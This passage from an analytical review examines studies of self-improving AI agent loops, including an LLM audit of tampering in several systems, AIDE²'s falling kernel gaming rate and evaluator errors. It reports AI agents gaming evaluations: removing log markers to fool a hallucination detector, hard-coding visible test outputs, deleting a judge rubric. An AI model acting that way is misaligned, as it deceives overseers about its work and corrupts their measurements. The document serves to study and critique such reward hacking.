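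Luna was less reliable at explaining what was wrong. It found the planted tampering and labeled its role correctly in 40.2% of cases, and found it and labeled the obligation correctly in 46.0%. Dividing by its recall suggests that, among the edits it found, about 54% of its role labels and 61% of its obligation labels were right. Some obligations overlap, which may explain part of the difficulty. For instance, leaving failed tasks out of an average makes the set incomplete and the measurement invalid.

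The test has two larger gaps. It contained no changes from ADAS or ScientistOne, so it does not directly measure Luna's accuracy on those systems. It also counted false alarms only on the planted harmless edits. Luna's flags on other lines in the original change did not affect its false-positive rate, because those lines had no verified labels.

### What the auditor flagged

For the real audit, Wang, Zhang and Shao used the main self-improvement runs from each system's paper. They left out baselines, as well as ablations, in which researchers disable part of a system to measure its contribution. Luna read each iteration once. The iteration counts below are calculated from the published totals and averages.

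| System | Iterations, approximately | Iterations flagged | Total findings | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6% | 145 | 1.12 |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3% | 21 | 0.18 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 140 | 63.1% | 166 | 1.18 |
| HyperAgents | 450 | 73.6% | 425 | 0.94 |
| ScientistOne | 54 | 29.6% | 17 | 0.31 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine figure probably does not include node 114, the agent that removed the markers used in a hallucination test. That edit came from a side experiment of 150 rounds, while the longest runs described in the audit lasted 80 to 100. If node 114 is not included, Luna's findings concern a different set of changes, and the best-documented case of gaming in this system cannot confirm them.

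The kinds of findings varied between systems. Evaluation accounted for 59% of findings in HyperAgents and 38% in AFlow. Execution was the most common kind in ADAS (42%) and ScientistOne (41%). Recording accounted for 30% of findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The findings also differed in the obligations they concerned. Procedural integrity accounted for half of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% in ADAS, while provenance accounted for 48% in AFlow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 27% concerned representational fidelity and 22% concerned completeness.

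Wang, Zhang and Shao conclude that a check aimed at one role or obligation would miss much of the tampering in other systems. That conclusion is sensible, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence. If Luna chooses the right role only about half the time, its errors could change the ranking of the roles within a system. Some of the percentages also rest on very few findings, with 8 behind the 38% for AFlow and 7 behind the 41% for ScientistOne.

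HyperAgents' high share of evaluation findings may partly reflect the kind of agent it builds. Its agents reviewed papers, and its meta agents wrote their own tools to track scores and detect lopsided predictions. In one run, the reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the meta agent added a check for this bias and corrected it, accuracy rose to 63%. Code like this produces judgements and measurements, so Luna could classify a fault in it as an evaluation finding even though the official scoring code had not changed.

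### How many of the flags could be false alarms

An iteration counts as flagged if Luna objects to just one of its edits, so large changes offer more chances for a false alarm. Suppose an iteration contains *n* harmless edits and Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

With ten edits, this is about 48%. Almost half of the completely clean iterations would therefore count as tampered.

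The same assumptions show how much the number of edits matters. Suppose some iterations also contain a single tampered edit, which Luna has a 74.9% chance of finding. The table shows what share of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations would then have to contain real tampering for Luna to flag 63.1% of all iterations.

| Harmless edits per iteration | Clean iterations flagged | Iterations with real tampering |
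|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 81% |
| 5 | 28% | 65% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% |
| 15 | 62% | 3% |

The same headline rate is compatible with tampering in most iterations or in almost none. The main text does not report the number of edits per iteration, so readers cannot tell which row is closest. Three harmless edits per iteration would produce roughly AFlow's 18.3% rate without any tampering. ScientistOne's 29.6% would take between five and six, and ADAS's 84.6% would take about 29, which makes false alarms of this kind a less convincing explanation for the ADAS rate.

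The true number of false alarms could be lower than this calculation suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol designed the planted harmless edits to resemble tampering and put them in places where tampering was possible. Many real edits, such as a clearer prompt or a tool for viewing part of a file, are much easier to recognize as harmless. False alarms may also cluster, in which case they would affect fewer iterations than the same number of independent errors. For example, a single mistake about how a program works may lead Luna to flag several edits in one iteration and none in the next.

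It could also be higher, because real scaffold changes may contain more than ten edits, and some of those edits are more ambiguous than ones written to satisfy a particular obligation. For example, an agent might replace a logging system without explaining whether later code still needs the old format. Luna would have to guess, without a matching version of the edit that shows the proper way to do it.

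Missed tampering, by contrast, makes the headline rates too low. Luna missed about a quarter of the planted cases, and it may miss more in real runs if the tampering there is less obvious or spread over several edits. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the headline rates.

If the 145 ADAS findings had fallen at random across the 130 iterations, about 67% of the iterations would contain at least one. Luna flagged 84.6%, so the findings were spread more evenly than chance would predict. Most ADAS agents may have shared the same real fault. Luna may also have repeatedly wrongly flagged some standard feature of ADAS code, or tended to report one problem for each new agent it inspected. Reading a few dozen of the findings would probably be enough to distinguish these explanations.

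The researchers inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the main text does not report the sample's size or the share of findings that held up. That share matters more here than the false-positive rate on planted edits. A second reading by Gemini 3.7 Flash would also have helped. It found only a quarter of the planted tampering but almost never flagged a harmless edit. With ten harmless edits per iteration, it would wrongly flag only about 2% of clean iterations, so a high rate of flagged iterations would be much harder to attribute to false alarms.

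### Findings that remained in the final agents

A bad edit matters more if later versions inherit it. For each iteration, Wang, Zhang and Shao identified the best agent by the system's own selection rule, traced its ancestors and counted the findings that were still active. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 active findings in HyperAgents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The released ADAS materials lacked the information needed to reconstruct lineages.

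In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow's runs lasted no more than 20 iterations, and several of its final agents had no findings in their ancestry.

These figures do not show that tampering helped an agent win. HyperAgents averaged 0.94 findings per iteration, so a lineage of five or six edits would accumulate about 5.2 even if findings had no effect on selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, three edits would be enough to reach 3.5. The main text does not give the length of the winning lineages. Lineages longer than these would mean that the winners had fewer findings per edit than the average agent. If the lineages were shorter, selection may have favoured the flagged edits, or the winners may have made larger changes with more to flag.

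The comparison between systems has the same problem, because a long run gives a lineage more time to collect findings. The low counts in AFlow therefore do not necessarily mean that its loop was better at removing findings. AFlow also had far fewer findings per iteration to begin with.

Luna's mistakes also carry forward in these counts. If it wrongly flags a harmless tool in the third iteration, every descendant that keeps the tool appears to contain tampering. The researchers do not explain in the main text how they determined that a finding was still active, or how they treated later edits that fixed only part of the problem.

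The audit reports no reruns of final agents with the flagged edits removed. Such reruns would show whether the edits had contributed to an agent's score. If the score stayed the same, the edits might still be worth correcting, but they would not explain the agent's success. If it fell, researchers would need to check whether the edits had exploited the evaluator or had helped with the task despite breaking a rule.

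### What the systems' developers reported

HyperAgents has a fixed evaluator, yet 59% of its 425 findings, or about 250, are edits involving evaluation. The way the program saves changes may explain this apparent conflict. According to the *meta agent* page in the HyperAgents documentation, which third parties wrote, the program restores the folder containing the official task and scoring code after the meta agent finishes, and only then saves the remaining changes for the new version.

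If the published runs used this code, no saved change could have rewritten the official scoring code in that folder. Most of the evaluation findings would then concern edits to the agents' own trackers, parsers and judging code. These edits could still mislead the meta agent about what had worked, and could affect the official score through the agent's output.

The held-out results also suggest that false records probably don't explain all of HyperAgents' improvement. On the full Polyglot benchmark, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. In paper review, its best agents had a median accuracy of 71.0% on held-out papers, compared with 63.0% for an existing AI reviewer. An agent cannot raise these scores by writing a better number in its own log. It could still benefit from shortcuts that work on the held-out tasks, such as accepting papers at the usual rate.

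Meng and colleagues expected some of ScientistOne's solutions to break the rules, so they use language models to look for code that reverse-engineers the scoring or hard-codes answers to known tests, and take a majority vote over several readings. The system removes flagged solutions only when it chooses its final result. Earlier selection rounds keep the highest-scoring branches without this filter, so a rule-breaking solution could influence the search before it is removed. This may account for some of Luna's findings.

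Meng and colleagues also reran the final solutions and found that the reported score was correct in all 12 papers they checked. This is good evidence that ScientistOne did not invent its final scores. Rerunning does not rule out solutions that exploit the evaluator, because those would earn the same inflated score again. The separate search for rule violations addresses that problem, but it depends on a language model's judgement, as Luna's audit does.

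The Darwin Gödel Machine presents the sharpest apparent contradiction. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, while Luna flagged 63.1% of the iterations. Both can be true, because an agent that mislabels a result or omits a log entry breaks one of the audit's obligations without necessarily acting maliciously or harming anything outside the experiment.

Their paper also describes the marker removal, so they evidently did not mean that every change had respected the evaluator. The audit's main text describes no case that would contradict them, such as an agent escaping its sandbox or deliberately destroying data. The closest category is authorization and access boundaries, but the main text does not report how many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 166 findings belong to it.

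## A self-rewriting research agent whose measured gaming fell

Several of the edits flagged in the audit stayed in a lineage until the end of its run, but in another system gaming became less common as the lineage grew. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that their first agent gamed 55% of a set of programming cases, while the last version their loop accepted gamed 32%. The loop did not measure gaming or use these cases to choose rewrites.

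The rates from Srikanth and colleagues measure how often finished agents, while writing other programs, gamed a score separate from the one used in the loop that produced them. This differs from earlier cases such as node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a rewrite that gamed the score of the loop that produced it.

### A search for better research agents

The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops a research agent called AIDE. AIDE starts from working code and a numerical score, then searches for changes that raise the score. It drafts new programs, repairs broken ones and refines promising ones. The researchers' system, AIDE², applies the same kind of search to AIDE's own scaffold.

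Version 0 was a simplified AIDE that always built on its highest-scoring program and included the full history of its attempts in most prompts. The loop could change both behaviors, as well as how the agent chose which program to submit. Every version tested used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its frozen model.

A separate agent proposed the rewrites, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the main run, this was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, so the system did not literally rewrite itself. In a follow-up, version 47 proposed the rewrites in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent proposed them.

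Each version worked on the same tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and scaffold design, with a fixed dollar budget per task. It saw a public score as it worked. Once it had submitted a program, the loop scored that program on private data. If *x̂*ₜ is the program that agent *a* submits for task *t*, and *T* is the number of tasks, the agent's grade is

*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *r*ₜ(*x̂*ₜ), summed over the tasks,

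where *r*ₜ is the private score. A new version replaced the current one only if its grade was higher. An agent therefore gained nothing by submitting a program that did well only on the public data.

This arrangement hid the private scores from the agent under test, but not from the agent that proposed rewrites. The proposer read the grades of earlier versions and could explore files from their evaluations. It could therefore have fitted the scaffold to the private data over many rounds.

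The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-designed agent. The average accepted rewrite added about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small relative to the variation between runs, so some of the seven may have been accepted by chance.

Luck and overfitting are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because version 85, the last one accepted, also beat version 0 on four outside benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems, version 85 scored 1,790, compared with 1,536 for version 0 and 1,511 for the human-designed agent. On FML-Bench, which uses machine learning research code, version 85 and the human-designed agent were nearly tied, at 19.9% and 19.6%.

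### A repair that could also raise the grade

A private scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. One of the agent's rewrites, version 85, includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a case of the system repairing an evaluator it might instead have exploited.

The repair seems legitimate, since a program that fails one case should not automatically lose credit for the others. But it could raise the grade without improving the agent's programs, so it is weak evidence that the loop selects for honest changes.

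It also complicates the comparison of grades. If earlier versions lost points because of the crash, part of the rise to 0.778 came from the patch. The researchers do not report how large that part was. They also do not explain how a change to the agent affected a private scoring script that the agent should not have been able to edit.

### Kernels that are fast only in the test

The test of gaming used GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, an agent replaces a standard operation with its own kernel. The benchmark checks that the output is correct and measures how much faster the new kernel runs in isolation.

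A kernel can do well there and still be useless for training a model. For example, it might work only for the array sizes in the test, or omit information needed to update the model's weights. Srikanth and colleagues therefore inserted the kernels into training programs for GPT-2 (a language model), a vision transformer and a convolutional network. Each of the 38 cases paired one kernel with one training program.

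A fixed rule decided what counted as gaming, with no AI judge. A kernel counted as gaming if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed there. Each agent had 20 steps per run, and the researchers averaged the speedups from three runs before applying the rule.

This rule avoids the biases of an AI judge, but it may count some legitimate kernels as gaming. Suppose an operation takes a tenth of the training time. A kernel that does it twice as fast shortens training by 5%, making it about 1.05 times as fast. If the researchers timed the whole training program, they would measure far less than half of the kernel's speedup even though it worked perfectly. This problem would not arise if they timed only the kernel inside that program, and their description could mean either.

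They also do not report whether the agents knew the kernels would be used for training. An agent told only to speed up an isolated operation might reasonably ignore what training requires. Its kernel would still count as gaming, but it would be weak evidence of the agent's willingness to cheat.

### What 38 cases can show

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Gaming rate | Cases out of 38 |
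|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

Version 85 gamed nine fewer cases than version 0, a difference of 24 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 45 points. If the agents had the same underlying rate of gaming, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% to 7% of the time, depending on the statistical test. This is suggestive evidence of a real fall, but its size is very uncertain.

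Version 85 and the human-designed agent differ by only three cases. The interval for that difference runs from 14 points in favour of the human-designed agent to 29 points in favour of version 85, so the result does not show that the loop produced an agent less prone to gaming than the one Weco's engineers designed.

These calculations ignore the fact that every agent faced the same 38 cases. Some kernels are probably much easier to game than others, and a paired test accounts for this by comparing the agents case by case. It uses only the cases on which they differ. The published totals fix the difference at nine but allow many patterns, including these:

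| Cases only version 0 gamed | Cases only version 85 gamed | Chance of a difference this large if the agents were equally prone to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 3 | 4% |
| 15 | 6 | 8% |
| 21 | 12 | 16% |

The same two percentages could therefore be strong or quite weak evidence of a change. Results for individual cases would settle this without new experiments, but Srikanth and colleagues do not publish them. For version 85 and the human-designed agent, even the clearest possible pattern, with three cases in one direction and none in the other, would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

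The cases may also overlap. If the same kernel went into two training programs, one mistake could count twice, making the evidence weaker than it looks. More importantly, all the evolved agents came from one run. The researchers completed two others but report no gaming rates for their final agents, so the fall could be specific to the lineage they tested.

An earlier set of figures also shows a fall. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consulting firm's summary of a post that Weco published in July, gives rates of 63% for version 0, 34% for version 85 and 42% for the human-designed agent. Those percentages match 24, 13 and 16 cases out of 38. The researchers may have repeated the runs or changed the rule, but neither source explains why the earlier and later figures differ.

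### Fewer exploits or fewer speedups

An agent that never makes a kernel faster has a gaming rate of zero under this rule. The rate is the product of two quantities:

gaming rate = share of cases with an isolated speedup × share of those speedups that fail in training

Suppose version 0 had sped up 30 kernels and 21 of those speedups had failed in training, while version 85 had sped up 17 and 12 had failed. The gaming rate would have fallen from 55% to 32% because version 85 found fewer speedups, even though about 70% of each agent's speedups failed.

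Srikanth and colleagues do not report how many kernels each agent sped up or how fast the kernels ran in training. Without a count of real speedups in training, readers can't tell whether the agents' work improved as their gaming fell. The outside benchmarks make a general loss of skill unlikely, but none of them involves writing GPU kernels.

### Possible causes of the fall

The most direct explanation is a new instruction in version 85's prompts. Whenever the agent asks the model for code, it tells the model that a private test will score the result and that robust, general solutions are preferable. Prompt wording had a large effect on gaming in *ImpossibleBench*, so this instruction could have made the model less likely to write kernels that worked only in the visible test.

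Version 85's new search method may also explain the fall in measured gaming. Version 0 kept refining its highest-scoring program, so once an exploit took the lead, most later attempts would build on it. Version 85 divides its drafts among five strategies, one of which calls for robust and simple solutions. It mostly uses strategies that have scored well but also tries the others, and every five steps it develops the best program under a different strategy. This gives an honest kernel more chances to improve, but it would reduce gaming only if that kernel eventually scored well enough for the agent to submit it.

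Two other changes probably had little effect. One makes the model try again when its code has fewer than 40 characters, but a kernel that short would be unlikely to pass the correctness check. The other penalizes programs whose scores are far from the median of the best candidates, to avoid choosing a lucky result. Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule on the outside tests and found that it never changed which program the agent chose. Noqta's account describes both as layers of a defence against gaming.

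Shorter prompts also did not give version 85 extra attempts in the kernel test, because every agent had the same 20 steps. Version 85 replaces the full history with a summary, which lets it take more steps only when the budget is in dollars. The shorter history might still have helped by showing the model fewer of its earlier exploits, though the researchers did not test this.

The grade may have favoured these changes. Among the rejected rewrites that received a grade, about a quarter had beaten the current version on the public score but not on the private one, so a loop that selected on public scores might have accepted them. Srikanth and colleagues call the lower gaming rate a property the loop "never explicitly optimized for". This is true for kernels, but the grade did reward a closely related behaviour, submitting programs whose public scores held up on private data.

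Srikanth and colleagues caution that the rates do not show which rewrites caused the fall. They say only that the robustness changes "may account" for it, and they describe the evolved agents as complex and difficult to interpret. The timing doesn't identify the cause either, because the count had already fallen from 21 to 15 by version 47. That version also replaced the full history with a summary, but the researchers do not say whether it had version 85's new instruction or search method. Removing one change at a time and repeating the kernel test would give better evidence of the cause.

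### An earlier study in which gaming grew

Earlier work had linked repeated optimization to more gaming. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied gaming in language models that revise their own outputs. Weco researchers then measured it in coding agents in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang, 2026). *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints that study as an appendix.

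Despite the title, those agents improved their solutions, not their scaffolds. The researchers gave three models 43 kernel tasks, with up to 100 steps per task. They counted a kernel as gaming if it ran faster in isolation but either failed in training or ran no faster there. The headline gaming rate rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

It is not entirely clear what this figure measures. The abstract calls it the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section calls it the gap between success on the visible test and success in training. The two measures differ whenever a kernel speeds up training without running faster in isolation. The study also reports an average gaming rate of 78.5% for the same basic agent after 100 steps. That is hard to reconcile with 57.8% if both are rates for the same runs.

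Part of the rise may also come from the agent finding more speedups overall. After 10 steps, it may not have found any speedup for many kernels, so those kernels cannot count as gaming. With 90 more steps, it finds more speedups, both genuine and false, and the gaming rate can rise even if the share of speedups that are false stays constant. The researchers suggest that early steps capture most of the genuine gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. Their figures are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

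An example from *SpecBench* shows how selection can make gaming worse. An agent had to write a compiler. One attempt produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A second attempt stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a table, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. AIDE's search chose the second attempt because its visible score was higher.

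More search did not always have this effect. *SpecBench* tracked the gap between visible and hidden test results on 30 large programming tasks. The typical gap grew in later steps with some search methods, but stayed fairly flat with a method that kept refining its best program so far. Extra steps did not reliably close the gap in any setting. The gap also includes failures from programs that are merely incomplete, such as a database whose features work separately but not together, so it does not measure gaming alone.

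The appendix study also tested a change to the scaffold that resembles one of the explanations for version 85. The agent periodically reviewed its own work for signs of gaming and added any warning to later prompts. With reviews after 15% of steps, the kernel gaming rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. Reviews after 10% or 20% of steps brought no improvement, an odd pattern that suggests noise. Reviewing every new best result lowered the rate to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. A scaffold that games less on kernels may therefore game more on other tasks, and Srikanth and colleagues measured version 85's gaming only on kernels.

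### Why both results can hold

The earlier study gave the same scaffold more steps in which to raise a visible score, while Srikanth and colleagues kept the number of steps at 20 and changed the scaffold. A better scaffold could therefore reduce gaming at every step budget, even if a larger budget still increased gaming for every scaffold.

The selection scores also differed. A search over kernels keeps whatever runs fastest in the visible test, so an exploit that fails only in training counts as an improvement. The loop that rewrote AIDE selected on private data, where many shortcuts that fit the public data would have scored badly. Whether more optimization increases or reduces gaming can therefore depend on whether the selection score rewards or penalizes the exploit. Selecting on private data doesn't protect against an exploit that works on both sets of data, such as one that uses a flaw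 in a shared scoring script.

The percentages cannot be compared directly because the studies used different models, partly different kernels and different definitions of gaming. For example, a kernel that was twice as fast in isolation but 1.1 times as fast in training would pass the earlier rule, but it would count as gaming under the new rule if that rule compares the same measurements.

Testing versions 0 and 85 at both 20 and 100 steps would separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the budget. The researchers would also need to repeat the improvement loop with selection on public scores, then run the kernel test on the resulting agents, to find out whether the private grade caused the fall. They report neither experiment. The second would require several loops of about eight days each to distinguish the effect of the grade from luck.

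## What the cases show about evaluator errors

The research agents that Srikanth and colleagues tested gamed a benchmark that had no influence on their selection. In most of the other documented cases, the flawed score also affected which versions were kept. The table compares eight cases. "Unclear" means the published account does not settle the question.

| Case | What the loop could edit | What failed in the evaluator | Could the agent or proposer see it? | How researchers found it | Did later versions inherit it? |
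|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, accuracy above 1000% | The improver program | Array comparison in the accuracy function | Unclear | Impossible score | Unclear |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, node 114 | The agent's code, including its logger | Detector that relied on markers in the log | Markers yes, detector no | Inspection of the top-scoring agent | No descendants reported |
| Wahi, deleted rubric | The judge's prompt | Error handler that filled in a 3 | Unclear | Human audit | The loop promoted it before the audit |
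| Wahi, standard wording | The agent's prompt | AI judge that favoured certain terms | Unclear | Separate measure of defects found | Unclear |
| Wahi, deleted tax rules | The agent's prompt | Wrong reference label | Yes, through the failed case | Unclear | Unclear |
| Harmony Harness variant, insecure code | The scaffold, but not the scoring files | Probably the narrow set of exploits | Its raw error output | Reading the code the agent wrote | Unclear |
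| Harmony Harness without file protection | The scaffold and the evaluation script | The script itself | Yes | A test that removed the protection | Unclear |
| AIDE², GPU kernels | The research agent's code | Speed test on isolated kernels | It saw the speed score | Running the kernels in training programs | The gaming rate fell from 55% to 32% |

Only one of the eight cases involved an edit to the scoring code, and Yu and colleagues had removed the protection on purpose. In the other seven, the scoring code ran as written, so locking it would not have prevented the misleading scores.

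Hiding the evaluator from the agent seems to reduce gaming but not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when the agent could read the checking functions, yet node 114 defeated a detector it could not read.

Impossible or perfect scores gave several cases away, so the table probably includes too many large exploits and too few small ones.

The last column has the weakest evidence. Wang, Zhang and Shao traced suspicious edits through whole lineages and found that some lasted to the end. But a language model flagged those edits, and many of the flags may be wrong.

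### Why the best score is usually too high

A loop that keeps the highest score will tend to overestimate its winner even if no version games anything. Suppose it tests 80 scaffolds. Each score *s* is the scaffold's true quality *q* plus an error *e*:

*s* = *q* + *e*

Suppose the true quality of scaffolds has a standard deviation of 5 points and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 7, roughly what chance produces when an agent with a 50% success rate attempts 50 randomly drawn tasks. Assume both are normally distributed, the error averages zero, and all draws are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 7²), or about 8.6 points.

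The best of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 21 points above the average scaffold. Differences in true quality account for 25/74 of the variance in the scores. Under these assumptions, the same share of the winner's lead is real on average:

21 × 25 / (25 + 49) ≈ 7 points

The other 14 points are luck. A perfect evaluator would have picked a scaffold about 12 points better than average, so the noise also lowers the real quality of the chosen scaffold by 5 points.

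Scoring each scaffold on 200 tasks instead of 50 halves the error to 3.5 points. The winner's apparent lead falls to about 15 points, of which 10 are real. This takes four times as many task runs, but a loop could keep the original number by testing only 20 scaffolds. Its winner would appear to lead by about 11 points, of which between 7 and 8 are real. Testing fewer scaffolds on more tasks would therefore yield slightly more real improvement here and overstate it by much less.

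Real loops violate these assumptions because child versions resemble their parents, so 80 versions offer fewer than 80 independent chances, and because broken scaffolds add a cluster of very low scores. The example shows the direction of the bias and is not an estimate for any system in the table.

A lucky grade can also block later progress. Srikanth and colleagues average several runs of each task, which reduces the error, but their loop still compares each new agent with the highest grade so far. If a loop never rescored its leader and the example's winner were in first place, a new version whose true lead is 12 points instead of 7 would have to be graded about nine points too high to replace it. With an error of 7 points, that would happen only about 10% of the time.

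### Holes that survive a retest

A test on new tasks removes the winner's luck on average because the winner draws a new error. A fixed hole in the evaluator adds the same bonus every time. If *r* is the random error and *b* is the bonus from an exploit, the score becomes

*s* = *q* + *r* + *b*

Suppose one of the 80 scaffolds in the example has found an exploit and is otherwise a typical candidate. If the exploit added no points, the scaffold's chance of winning would be 1 in 80. A bonus of 10 points from the exploit raises that chance to about 12%, and 25 points raises it to about 68%. Even a rare exploit can therefore determine the result of a search, because the loop selects for high scores.

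When the winning code owes its score to an evaluator error, rerunning it makes the problem worse, because a stable score looks reliable. Overfitted code also keeps its extra points in a rerun, but it usually loses them on new tasks.

An evaluator can also reward the same lucky result repeatedly. Google Cloud recommends evaluating evolved programs with fixed random seeds, the starting values for generating random numbers. Fixed seeds make comparisons fairer and reruns easier to check. However, a program that happens to do well on one seed will do well on it in every rerun, and later edits can build on that accident. Held-out tests of the winning programs should therefore use new seeds as well as new tasks.

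### How descendants lock an error in

A child inherits its parent's code, including any exploit, but it gets its own score, so a parent's lucky score does not carry over. Once every candidate in a round gains the same 10 points from an exploit, those points no longer affect the ranking. The loop can still find real improvements, and the scores will correctly rank the children while overstating the quality of all of them.

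Removing the exploit then becomes very hard. A child that removes it loses 10 points, while its 79 siblings keep theirs. Under the example's assumptions, an otherwise typical child would win less than once in 2,000 rounds, compared with once in 80 if the exploit gave no bonus. The figure depends heavily on the normal distribution's thin tails, but the child would be at a disadvantage under almost any distribution.

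Loops that maintain several versions at once are less exposed to evaluator errors. Yu and colleagues let a new version of Harmony Harness replace at most two of the versions that their search maintains for different balances of functionality and security. They set this limit to preserve variety, but it also prevents a version that exploits the evaluator from taking over the whole search in one round. The protection is temporary because that version's descendants can replace others later.

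Old scores stay in the archive after developers fix an evaluator. Shah and Kathrotia warn that when developers tighten an agent's safety rules, outdated scores in an archive can keep unsafe versions in use. Similarly, a version that scored 90% by exploiting the old evaluator would keep that score after the fix, and a version that did the tasks legitimately would have to beat it under the new evaluator. Researchers therefore need to rescore old versions whenever they fix an evaluator.

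### Errors that an edit creates

Control of the scaffold allows another kind of error, because the scaffold produces much of the evidence from which an evaluator calculates the score. Let *x* be what happened during a run, *L*ₕ(*x*) the record that scaffold *h* writes about it, and *g* the scoring function:

*s* = *g*(*L*ₕ(*x*))

An agent can exploit an existing flaw in the scoring function *g* by producing an *x* that *g* misjudges. An edit can instead change *L*ₕ, so that a scoring function that worked on the old records misjudges the new ones. Node 114 did this when it stopped writing the markers that the hallucination detector needed.

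The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp. A detector that passes any log without markers is flawed from the start, but testing it on the original agent would not reveal the flaw, because that agent always wrote markers when it used a tool. Evidence that an evaluator is accurate is therefore no longer valid once an edit changes the records the evaluator reads. Wahi's deleted rubric has elements of both errors, because the rule that turned unreadable judgements into 3s already existed and the edit made every judgement unreadable.

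Held-out tasks offer no protection if the same altered logger records them. A more direct check is to pass an invented tool call through each new version's logging code and reject the version if the detector misses it. In node 114, this would probably have exposed the missing markers without anyone reading the code.

A scaffold with write access to the shared archive could cause errors in the records of other versions. It could gain an advantage over a rival whose record is missing or wrong, even if its own score is accurate. None of the documented cases establishes that this happened.

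Some edits to scoring fix errors, as the patch in version 85 of AIDE² did. A rule that treats every scoring change as an attack would discard these fixes, so it makes sense to have a person review scoring changes instead.

### A proof that some distortion remains

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that gaming follows from measuring only part of what matters. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

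In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among *N* qualities of its work, and more effort on any quality brings diminishing returns. The evaluator measures only *K* of the qualities, where *K* is smaller than *N*. If *wᵢ* is the true importance of quality *i* and *rᵢ* is its weight in the score, the agent acts as if its importance were

λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for a measured quality

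(1 − λ)*wᵢ* for an unmeasured quality

The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the score drives the agent's behaviour compared with the real goal. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into unmeasured qualities and usually puts in less. The total value of its work is therefore lower than the same effort could have achieved.

Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluator's score measures only one of them, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. The ideal split of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50, but the agent spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the other. Compared with the ideal, the measured quality is 26% higher and the total value is 5% lower. With λ at 0.1, the total value is only about 0.1% lower.

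The proof guarantees that a gap exists but doesn't establish a minimum size for it. It also compares the agent with an ideal use of the same effort, not with the agent's earlier versions. A better scaffold can let the agent accomplish more with the same model, so both the score and the true quality can rise while some distortion remains. The result is compatible with real gains on held-out tasks and with the falling gaming rate of AIDE².

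Wang and Huang also argue that adding tools makes the problem grow without limit. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and some pairs of tools add another because an agent can combine them badly. If one pair in ten adds a quality, 10 tools create 14.5 qualities on average and 100 tools create 595. An evaluator that measures one quality per tool would cover 69% of them with 10 tools and 17% with 100.

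However, falling coverage does not establish that the distortion gets worse. The proof of that step cites the earlier result, which shows only that a distortion exists. Extending the two-quality example gives a counterexample. If the number of equally important qualities rises from 2 to 100 and only one is still measured, the loss of total value shrinks from 5% to 0.5%. The agent still favours the measured quality, but that quality is now a small part of the work.

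The theory fits Wahi's standard-wording case well, since the score gave too much weight to vocabulary. The gaming did not require the frozen model to aim for a high score, because the loop selected for high scores.

The proof assumes that the evaluator keeps measuring its chosen qualities correctly, so it does not cover node 114, where an edit broke the hallucination test's measurement of invented tool calls. Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent above some level of capability will devote resources to degrading its own evaluation, and that greater capability could then leave its designer worse off. Their conjectures concern outputs that are hard to assess rather than edits to evaluator code. Node 114's rewritten log resembles such an output, but an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced it with only a small change to a logging function. The case therefore gives little support to the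 idea of a threshold that only very capable agents cross.

### Frozen weights and a changing scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask whether an agent must level off if its model never changes. They start from simple arithmetic. If the quality of a draft *V*(*z*) cannot exceed 1, and round *t* raises it by at least *η*ₜ on average, then

Σ *η*ₜ ≤ 1 − *V*(*z*₀)

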